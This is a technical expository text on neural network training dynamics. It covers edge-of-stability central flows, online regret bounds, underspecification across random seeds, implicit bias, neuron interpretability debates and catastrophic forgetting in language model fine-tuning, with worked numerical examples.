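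Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Apart from a cubic term that damps the cycle, the loss is

½yx² − ε(x + y)

where ε is a small number. This is a valley with its floor near x = 0, and y is both the position along the valley and its sharpness. Each step changes y by η(ε − x²/2). While x is small, y creeps upward and the loss slowly falls. With a learning rate of 0.3, y passes the threshold at about 6.67, and x starts to swing. Once x² exceeds 2ε, y moves back down.

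### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues' central flow describes the average path through these swings as a smooth curve. When one direction is at the edge, its equation is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swing. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, and in the valley example it is 2ε. Substituting that value removes exactly the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness. The flow follows the rest of the gradient, which keeps it on the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the flow follows the loss gradient downhill.

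Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises, because removing part of the gradient can't make the rest point uphill. The loss may, however, fall more slowly than it would without the limit on sharpness. The actual loss is higher by σ²/η on average, because the weights are mostly on the valley's walls. This excess varies, so the measured loss can rise even while the loss along the central flow falls.

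This guarantee about the flow applies to gradient descent only as far as the flow tracks the real weights. In experiments on several kinds of network, the flow tracked the weights closely. It became less accurate at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and some of its errors were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow by informal averaging and studied only training on the full dataset.

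In September 2026 Berthier identified conditions under which the central flow emerges as a limit of gradient descent. The loss must be the sum of a steep valley and a much weaker slope along its floor, with ε setting the strength of the slope. As ε shrinks, the training dynamics separate into three timescales. The weights swing from one step to the next, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. At ε = 0.0001, the cycles take on the order of 100 steps and the drift on the order of 10,000. Averaging over the swings and the cycles gives the central flow.

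The derivation is not a full proof, and Berthier describes its results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It assumes that the path settles to a limit as ε shrinks and that this limit never exceeds the sharpness threshold. The second assumption can fail. Without the −εx term in the example, x becomes so small on the way up the valley that the swings take a long time to build after y passes the threshold. By the time they have built up, the sharpness is far too high, and in Berthier's simulation the correction was so large that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that some sideways disturbance, such as noise or rounding error, is needed to start the swings in time.

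In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) also derived central flows for momentum and Adam. For Adam, the sharpness has to be measured after rescaling each weight as the optimizer does.

According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), sharpness measured on the full dataset does not always show whether SGD is stable, but a related measure computed on the batches settles at 2/η.

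Two 2026 studies of language models had different results on whether training with small batches occurs at the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. Training was often at the edge, but not with small batches or after a large enough cut in the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues found their 150-million-parameter model at the edge at all three batch sizes they tried, including a batch of one. The results differ partly because the two groups tested for the edge differently. Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate, while Meterez and colleagues also varied the batch size and found an edge governed by noise at small batch sizes.

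Cai and colleagues also found directions of downward curvature throughout training, so these models were not at minima. Not every learning rate is safe at the edge of stability. At a peak rate of 0.04, about ten times the estimated stable limit, training ended with a higher loss.

### Regret when data arrive in a stream

The results so far assume a fixed loss. In online updates, each new example has its own loss, and lowering that one may raise others. Zinkevich (2003) analysed gradient descent in this setting in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. In each round t, the learner chooses weights θₜ, and only then sees the loss function ℓₜ and incurs the loss ℓₜ(θₜ). His analysis needs no statistical assumptions about the sequence of losses, as Kakade stresses in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*.

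Since the losses could all be high, an absolute guarantee is impossible. The standard measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single setting of the weights, chosen with hindsight:

regret = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ)

Suppose the allowed weights form a convex region of diameter D (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and no gradient is longer than G. If every loss is convex, meaning that its graph never goes below any of its tangents, then gradient descent has regret at most DG√T after T rounds, so the average regret per round is at most DG/√T, which falls toward zero as T grows.

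The proof follows the distance from the current weights to the best fixed weights, θ*. A gradient step changes the squared distance by

−2η gₜ · (θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖²

If the step leaves the allowed region, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest allowed point, which can't take them further from θ*. Because ℓₜ is convex,

ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(θ*) ≤ gₜ · (θₜ − θ*)

So whenever the learner does worse than θ*, the first term pulls the weights toward θ*. The squared distance starts at D² or less and can't fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Adding up all the rounds gives

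regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTG²/2

and choosing η = D/(G√T) makes the right-hand side equal to DG√T. This choice requires knowing T in advance. Kim (2022), in *Research Paper Review*, gives Zinkevich's version, which uses a learning rate of 1/√t in round t and also has regret of order √T.

The proof fails for deep networks at the step that uses convexity. Suppose the two-weight network starts at u = 2.8, w = −0.7 and receives x = 2 with correct answer 1 in every round. Its loss is 0.5 each round, whereas u = 1, w = 0.5 would give zero loss. The gradient is zero, so the convexity inequality would require 0.5 ≤ 0. The weights never change, so the regret after T rounds is 0.5T, which grows like T instead of √T.

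Even with convex losses, low regret doesn't mean that old examples stay learned. Regret counts the loss on each example once, using the weights in place when it arrived, so it doesn't measure how well the final weights fit earlier examples. Take a model with no hidden layer, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, whose weights start at zero and which learns with a rate of 0.1. It is trained on 1,000 copies of the input (1, 0) with answer 1, and then on 1,000 copies of (1, 1) with answer 0. Its weights reach (1, 0) in the first half and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. The weights (1, −1) would fit both examples exactly, so the model's regret equals its total loss, which is only about 4 over all 2,000 rounds. But its answer to the first input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

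If the correct answers do change, the best fixed weights may be a poor standard, since a learner could match them and still be wrong most of the time. Zinkevich also compared the learner with a moving target, z₁, z₂, …, which can be the best weights for each round. Let P be the total distance the target moves. Each move can bring the target further from the learner, and adding these increases to the proof gives

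regret ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηTG²/2

A faster-moving target calls for a higher learning rate, which makes the second term larger. With the best choice of η, the bound becomes G√(T(D² + 2DP)), so the average regret goes to zero if P grows more slowly than T. But if the target moves by a thousandth of D in every round, the bound on the average regret levels off at about 0.045DG.

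## What a low loss leaves undetermined

Training lowers a network's loss on one set of examples. Developers then test the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training, and usually take a good score as a sign that the network has learned the task. But many different networks can earn the same score. They may disagree on kinds of input that neither set contains, and even networks that agree on every input may compute their answers differently.

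### Same score, different answers

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. To see how much such models differ, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

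On ordinary test images, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Despite their nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images, pairs of networks gave different labels to 16% of those images on average, and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

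Properties other than accuracy can also vary between seeds. In the same study, the correlation between gender and occupation in the answers of BERT, a language model, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed.

Seeds still matter in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. All three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy on held-out data also varied, so the case for underspecification is weaker than with ResNet-50. Even so, the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe in the study, and it overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

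Other behaviour barely depends on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, with three seeds each. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a learning score computed from accuracy, though a tenth of the gaps exceeded about 0.160. The few phenomena with large gaps tended to be the ones the models had learned least well.

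*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models' predictions for individual words. The models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which includes ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Until about training step 256, models with different seeds became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they learned to use context, although their losses kept falling.

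Two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose the next word is A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and C 20% of the time. Two models that give each word a probability of one third make the same predictions and have an average loss of 1.10. If training changes one model's probabilities for A, B and C to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other's to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), both losses fall to 1.01, but the models now give different probabilities for B and C.

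After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. For rare words, the models ended further apart than they had begun. The trend with size suggests that today's larger models may agree more closely, at least on common words, but this extrapolates far beyond 410 million parameters.

### What narrows the choice

Many functions can fit the same training data, and the training method helps determine which one the model learns. A simple example is a model with no hidden layer, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. If its only training data is the input (2, 1) with correct answer 3, any weights on the line 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 fit exactly. For squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1), perpendicular to that line. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at (1.2, 0.6),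 the point on the line closest to zero.

The same argument works with more examples and more weights. Each step adds a combination of the inputs to the weights, so if training starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, that fit is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. D'Amour and colleagues use this result in their analysis of underspecification.

The result depends on the starting point and the optimizer. From (0, 1), gradient descent would reach (0.8, 1.4) instead, and the simplified Adam that Qu and colleagues analysed goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An online update starts from the old weights, so in this model plain gradient descent finds the weights closest to them that fit the new data exactly.

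Classifiers usually train on a different loss. If the labels are +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the model's output. This loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. When some weights classify every example correctly, gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the size of the weights, and only their direction can settle. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a model with no hidden layer, this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length.

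For example, take two inputs, (1, 0) and (3, 3), both with label +1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), because tilting toward the second input would reduce the first input's margin, which is the smaller of the two. But the first step from zero points along (4, 3), about 37 degrees away, since both examples start with the same error. As training continues, an example's influence shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is its margin, so the second input soon has almost no influence and the direction begins to turn toward (1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, it is still about 4 degrees off after 10,000 steps and about 2 degrees off after ten million. The model classifies both examples correctly from the first step, but its answers to some other inputs can keep changing long afterwards.

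Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a weaker version of this result for deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, as in the two-weight network. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, training with very small steps moves the direction of its weights toward a stationary point of the margin problem. There may be many such points, and not all of them have the maximum margin.

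The network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and units, also limits which functions can fit the data. Suppose the two-weight network fits x = 1 with correct answer 2. Then w must be positive and u·w must equal 2, so the network returns 2x for every positive input and zero for every negative one, however the weights were found. But with the input (2, 1), the architecture allowed a line of functions that fit, and the optimizer determined which one training reached. Researchers disagree about which of these cases is closer to a real network.

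Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they called guess and check, in which they drew a network's weights at random repeatedly until the network classified every training example correctly. On small sets of images, networks found this way classified new images about as well as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization does not require a special bias in gradient descent, because most of the weights that fit the data well already generalize.

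Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein replied in 2024 with experiments that varied the width and depth of the networks separately. Making networks wider improved generalization under SGD but not under random guessing, so they attributed this improvement to SGD. Adding layers made generalization worse under both methods, which they attributed to the architecture. So each side is right about part of the effect, at least for small datasets. Neither experiment can settle the question for large datasets, because random guessing would take far too many tries. A network that guessed by coin flip would label 20 two-class examples correctly about once in a million tries, and ImageNet has more than a million examples.

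### One function, many sets of weights

Even a dataset that contained every possible input would not determine the weights. In the two-weight network, (u, w) = (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both return x for every positive input and zero for every negative one, yet for x = 4 the hidden activity h is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. The same rescaling symmetry applies separately to each unit in a wider ReLU layer, so 1,000 hidden units give 1,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing any output. Weight decay does favour some of these settings, because it penalises the sum of squared weights. That sum is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), which is the smallest value for any weights that compute this function.

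Swapping hidden units is also a symmetry, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orders that all give the same outputs. We therefore have no reason to expect the seventh unit in one training run to do the same job as the seventh unit in another.

Rotation is a symmetry only in some parts of a network. If one layer's output goes into another table of weights with no nonlinear function between them, a developer can rotate the activations and rotate the second table to compensate. Parts of a transformer's attention mechanism work like this. ReLU breaks the symmetry. It turns the weighted sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and no rotation can turn (1, 0) into (1, 1) because their lengths differ. The axes defined by the individual units in a ReLU layer are therefore not arbitrary.

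Networks related by a symmetry carry out essentially the same calculation, but other networks can produce the same outputs by substantially different calculations. Suppose the correct output is 2|x|, and two networks both produce it for every input. The "shared" network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to get |x|, then multiplies the sum by a single weight of 2. The "split" network multiplies ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) by separate weights of 2, then adds the results. Raising the shared network's weight to 2.2 makes both sides of the V-shaped graph steeper, while raising one of the split network's weights makes only one side steeper.

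### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found this kind of difference in networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder. Visitors to this website picked the images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind those images to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull. The two images look identical, and because training covered the whole image, there were no unseen pixels on which their outputs could differ.

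The networks have very different internal representations. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the two sides do not become symmetric until the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing any weight distorted the picture with no obvious meaning.

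Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes a single regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in separate pieces, and entangled because features that ought to be independent affect one another. The split network for 2|x| is fractured but not entangled, since each of its weights controls only one side.

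Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network's features are tidy but don't line up with individual units. They re-expressed each layer's activity along its directions of greatest variation, and they also moved all the weights together in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of units. The contrast between the networks remained in both tests. It also appeared with two other Picbreeder images, and when the SGD network used only ReLU.

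Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain and do not claim the problem is unique to SGD. They cite earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm evolved much larger networks than the originals when it had to reproduce existing Picbreeder images. The problem may therefore come more from working toward a fixed target than from using gradients. Picbreeder's visitors had no such target, and an ancestor of the skull was already symmetric long before it looked like a skull.

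The evidence from language models is more tentative. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right all three times, but with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese it was wrong all three times. GPT-4 gets both right, but its correct answers alone don't show whether it learned one general procedure for adding or has several separate procedures that now all work.

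### Evidence for common structure

Other researchers have found that separately trained networks come to resemble one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different kinds of models, including image models and language models, converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They compared models by checking whether the same items were close neighbours in both. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement. Their measure is also unaffected by rotations, reordered units and overall scale, so it would treat the two-weight networks (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) as identical.

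*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared small language models trained from four seeds by mapping how their internal components responded to different patterns of text. The maps were very similar at a large scale, and all four had a distinctive region for spacing, though it developed differently in two of them. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), 14-million-parameter models with different seeds learned to interpret ambiguous words along similar paths. But the attention heads (components that move information between words) most important for this were in different layers. Reordering units within a layer cannot explain this difference, so these models seem to do the same job with different internal arrangements.

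Part of the resemblance may come from architecture. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that a transformer's final layer computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the activations. They prove that any property the model reads out this way must lie along the same direction, or within the same small set of directions, in every context.

Researchers trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden activity reached only about 20%. With some other seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A linear output layer therefore rules out some internal arrangements that a nonlinear one permits. It does not determine which directions a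 network will use, so these can still differ between seeds.

### Readable neurons and fractured networks

Work on individual neurons gives a more favourable picture of what training produces. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

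The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had been a standard example of neurons that nobody could interpret. Improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Evidently, training by gradient descent does not inevitably produce neurons that can't be interpreted.

Several other studies support using neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break activity down into simpler features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model from the same family as Cammarata's. When they switched off the weakest 92.2%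 of activations in its expert layers, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons that distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some individual neurons do unrelated jobs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it asks about a password cracker called John the Ripper, so it makes the same contribution to answers on subjects that have little in common.

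*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on a given token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results do not test whether each neuron has one main job, but they suggest that a complete account of one prediction could still be very long even if every neuron in it were easy to describe.

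The findings about neurons only partly conflict with the fractured entangled picture. In the split network for 2|x|, each hidden unit handles one side of zero, so an audit would find its neurons easy to interpret. The network is still fractured, because nothing in it represents the symmetry between the two sides. A network can therefore have readable neurons and still duplicate calculations. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest this could also be true of language models. They found that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Some of these paths may be duplicates of the kind Kumar and colleagues describe, though they could also be useful backups.

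Researchers disagree about entanglement. Kumar and colleagues suggest that neurons respond to unrelated concepts because the underlying circuitry is fractured and entangled. If such neurons are as rare as Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap report, large models offer much less evidence of entanglement than Kumar and colleagues supposed. Their skull network may be a poor guide to large models because it learned a single image. They also say that training on many more examples might lead a network to unify its separate pieces.

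A more direct test would adapt their weight sweeps to a large model. Researchers could alter the weights a model uses for addition problems about pencils and see whether its answers to the same problems about chickens change in the same way. If they do, the model probably uses one procedure for both. If those answers stay correct, it has at least two. Even accurate descriptions of individual neurons can't show which is the case.

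## How learning one thing changes other behaviour

Training a model on one more addition problem about pencils changes its weights, so it may also change the model's answers about chickens. For a small training step, a short formula gives the approximate size of this side effect.

### The one-step formula

Let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output f(x) changes as each weight changes. If the loss is half the squared error, the chain rule makes its gradient equal to the error, f(x) − y, times this list. One step of gradient descent on the input x therefore changes the weights by

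Δθ = −η · error · ∇f(x)

The output for another input, x′, responds to the new weights at its own rates, ∇f(x′). Multiplying each weight's change by its rate and adding the results gives

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · error · K(x′, x)

Here K(x′, x), the tangent kernel, is the inner product ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x), found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. A weight contributes to K only if both outputs depend on that weight.

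In a model with no hidden layer, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the output gradient is the input, and the formula is exact. Suppose the output for (1, 0) is 1 too low, so the error is −1, and the learning rate is 0.5. One step raises that output by 0.5. The input (0.6, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.6 with (1, 0), so its output rises by 0.3. The output for (0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 0), stays the same, and the output for (−0.6, 0.8) falls by 0.3. The formula doesn't use the correct answers for these other inputs, so the step changes their outputs by the same amounts whether or not those outputs were already correct.

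In the two-weight network, K(x′, x) is (u² + w²) · x · x′ when both inputs and w are positive. For the earlier worked example (u = 3, w = 0.5, x = 2, correct answer 1, learning rate 0.01), the formula predicts that the output for x = 4 will fall by 1.48, and the actual fall is 1.47.

Networks with identical outputs can have different kernels. The shared and split networks for 2|x| are an example when only their weights of 2 are trained. In the shared network, x = 1 and x = −1 use the same weight, so K between them is 1 and an update that raises one output raises the other equally. In the split network, they use different weights, so K is 0 and training on x = 1 doesn't change the output at x = −1.

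The shared network is better if the whole V should be steeper, because it has learned about both sides from one example. But if only the right side should be steeper, the shared network is worse, because it has also changed the left side, which was already correct. Researchers call the helpful effect transfer and the harmful one interference, but both come from the same term in the formula.

### Catastrophic forgetting

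In an experiment reported in 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used backpropagation to teach a small network 17 addition problems involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number 2. Within a few rounds it got most of the first set wrong, and soon it got none of them right. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but usually much less completely.

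The one-step formula accounts for this. The two sets of problems used overlapping patterns of activity, and therefore many of the same weights, but required different answers. Each step on the new set also changed the network's answers to the old set, and because the two sets were not shuffled together, no later steps on the old problems corrected the damage.

A network can forget one task while learning another even when it has the capacity for both. The model that learned (1, 0) and then (1, 1) lost half of its first answer, although one setting of the weights fits both examples. Remedies such as replaying old examples or anchoring important weights are meant to steer training toward weights that fit both tasks.

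Fine-tuning can make a large language model somewhat worse at tasks that the new data don't cover, or leave its knowledge intact but stop it from using that knowledge in the expected way. These outcomes are more common than a total loss of earlier knowledge, which is rare.

### Collision and erosion in language models

A language model has many outputs, one probability for each token in its vocabulary, so the formula needs some changes. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland adapted it to fine-tuning in 2025. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of training on a single token.

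The formula now has a list of errors, one per token, instead of a single error. Each entry is 1 for the correct token or 0 for any other token, minus the probability the model gives that token. Ren and colleagues call this list the token force. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the training text has A. The force is (0.8, −0.7, −0.1), which pushes A up and B down. In another context, the model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the correct token is B, so the force is (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The inner product of the two forces is −0.21, so if the model's internal activity is similar in the two contexts, training on A in the first will make B less likely in the second.

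This direct effect comes from the readout, the final layer that scores each token. The force reaches earlier layers only after passing back through the readout, which mixes tokens with similar readout weights. Training on one word can therefore affect a different word. To test this, Ren and colleagues used the formula to match English maths problems with their translations into four other languages. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found 44.5% of the translations using the direct effect alone and 60% after adding the effect through earlier layers, compared with 2% expected from guessing.

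Ren and colleagues describe two ways such effects can add up to forgetting. One is a collision, in which a few training tokens conflict strongly with the model's predictions. They detect these tokens by the squared length of the force, which they call the token's energy and which cannot exceed 2. Energy is high when the model confidently predicted a different token from the one in the training text, not when it was merely unsure. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1% and some other token 98%, the energy is about 1.94. If the correct token has almost no probability but the rest is spread evenly over 100 tokens, it is only about 1.01.

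As a remedy, Ren and colleagues tried skipping high-energy tokens while fine-tuning three models on 50,000 maths problems with written solutions. Skipping tokens with an energy above 1.5 or 1.8 lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At a threshold of 1.0, which excludes many ordinary tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended with about the same maths score as before training.

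The protection was modest at the usual learning rate. On an instruction-following test, the smallest model's score fell from 42.1% to 27.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 28.7% when training skipped tokens above 1.5. A related method that gives less weight to confident conflicts helped more at higher learning rates, but its advantage over ordinary training was only about one point on most tests. Collisions probably caused little of the damage in these runs.

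The other route is erosion, in which many weak conflicts all push the same way. For example, a multiple-choice question may tell the model to reply with only A, B, C or D. Training on each written maths solution makes the model slightly more likely to start its answer with words such as "To solve this", and slightly less likely to start with one of the letters. Each token does little harm, but the effects add up over a great many tokens.

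After the maths training, Qwen3-4B put only 40% of its probability on the four answer letters at the start of its response, down from 98%. Its accuracy barely changed, falling from 69.4% to 68.1% when the graders accepted a letter found anywhere in the response. The model could still answer the questions, but it had started to write out solutions without being asked to.

Since erosion does not depend on high-energy tokens, Ren and colleagues instead tried to reduce it by changing the labels in the maths data from "Question" and "Answer" to "Problem" and "Result", to make the training contexts less like the multiple-choice ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the multiple-choice questions still labelled "Question" and "Answer".

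| Training | Replies that break the letter-only rule | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 89.2% |
| Skipping tokens with energy above 1.5 | 55.1% | 87.8% |
| Different labels in the maths data | 31.5% | 89.8% |

The new labels shifted much of the forgetting to prompts that used the same labels. When the multiple-choice questions also used "Problem" and "Result", the model broke the rule 94.9% of the time. Changing the labels is therefore useful to a developer who knows which format users will see, but it doesn't stop the forgetting. It also made almost no difference to the smallest model, which broke the rule more than 99% of the time with or without the new labels.

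### Learning from the model's own answers

The source of the training data also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source, often a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter language model learning maths, chemistry or tool use, and on a robot-control model. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their old abilities.

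To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network that they could train many times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, so that many different sets of label probabilities were equally good. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures.

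The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the new one, measured on the digits. This is the average of ln(p/q) over the possible answers, weighted by p, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and new models give to an answer. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and the change in hidden activity explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can calculate the KL divergence without any data from the old tasks.

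RL tends to keep this divergence small because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and both B and C are correct. Discarding A and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.25 and C 0.75. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the always-correct distribution closest to the original model when the two models' roles in the divergence are reversed, so that the average uses the new probabilities. Its divergence is 0.92, whereas a supervised dataset in which the answer is always B would pull the model toward a divergence of 2.30.

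In the digit experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that were closest to the original model's predictions. So RL's advantage comes from staying close to the original model, and RL is only one way to do that. Their proof concerns an idealised form of RL, and they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage performance on old ones. The work on token forces suggests part of an answer. A model rarely writes tokens it assigns very low probability, so its own answers contain few high-energy tokens.

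*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models forget less with RL than with supervised training. After supervised training on general-knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on others. With RL it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the others. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and when they used a simpler form of RL. The model also forgot little with supervised training if it wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data.

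However, the link with KL divergence was weaker in these experiments. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Some results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model are hard to reconcile with a general law. RL on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while supervised training on general knowledge produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Comparisons within one task may also be more meaningful than comparisons between tasks, because longer answers give the models more places to differ.

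That loss of 34.6 points is also surprising because the training data were correct answers that the model itself had written before training began. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, these should be nearly ideal, because they come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Yet the model ended much further from its starting point than it did with RL, where the divergence was 4.1. One possible reason is that the dataset held at most five answers per question and training went through it twice at a high learning rate, which could make the model far more certain of those particular answers.

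### Is backpropagation to blame?

Supervised fine-tuning and RL both use backpropagation, so backpropagation can't explain the difference between them. It could still make networks trained with either method forget more than necessary.

Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that backpropagation causes unnecessary interference. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear cannot hear the water because its ear is injured, but it still smells the salmon. If its brain learned by backpropagation, the missing sound would also weaken its expectation of the smell.

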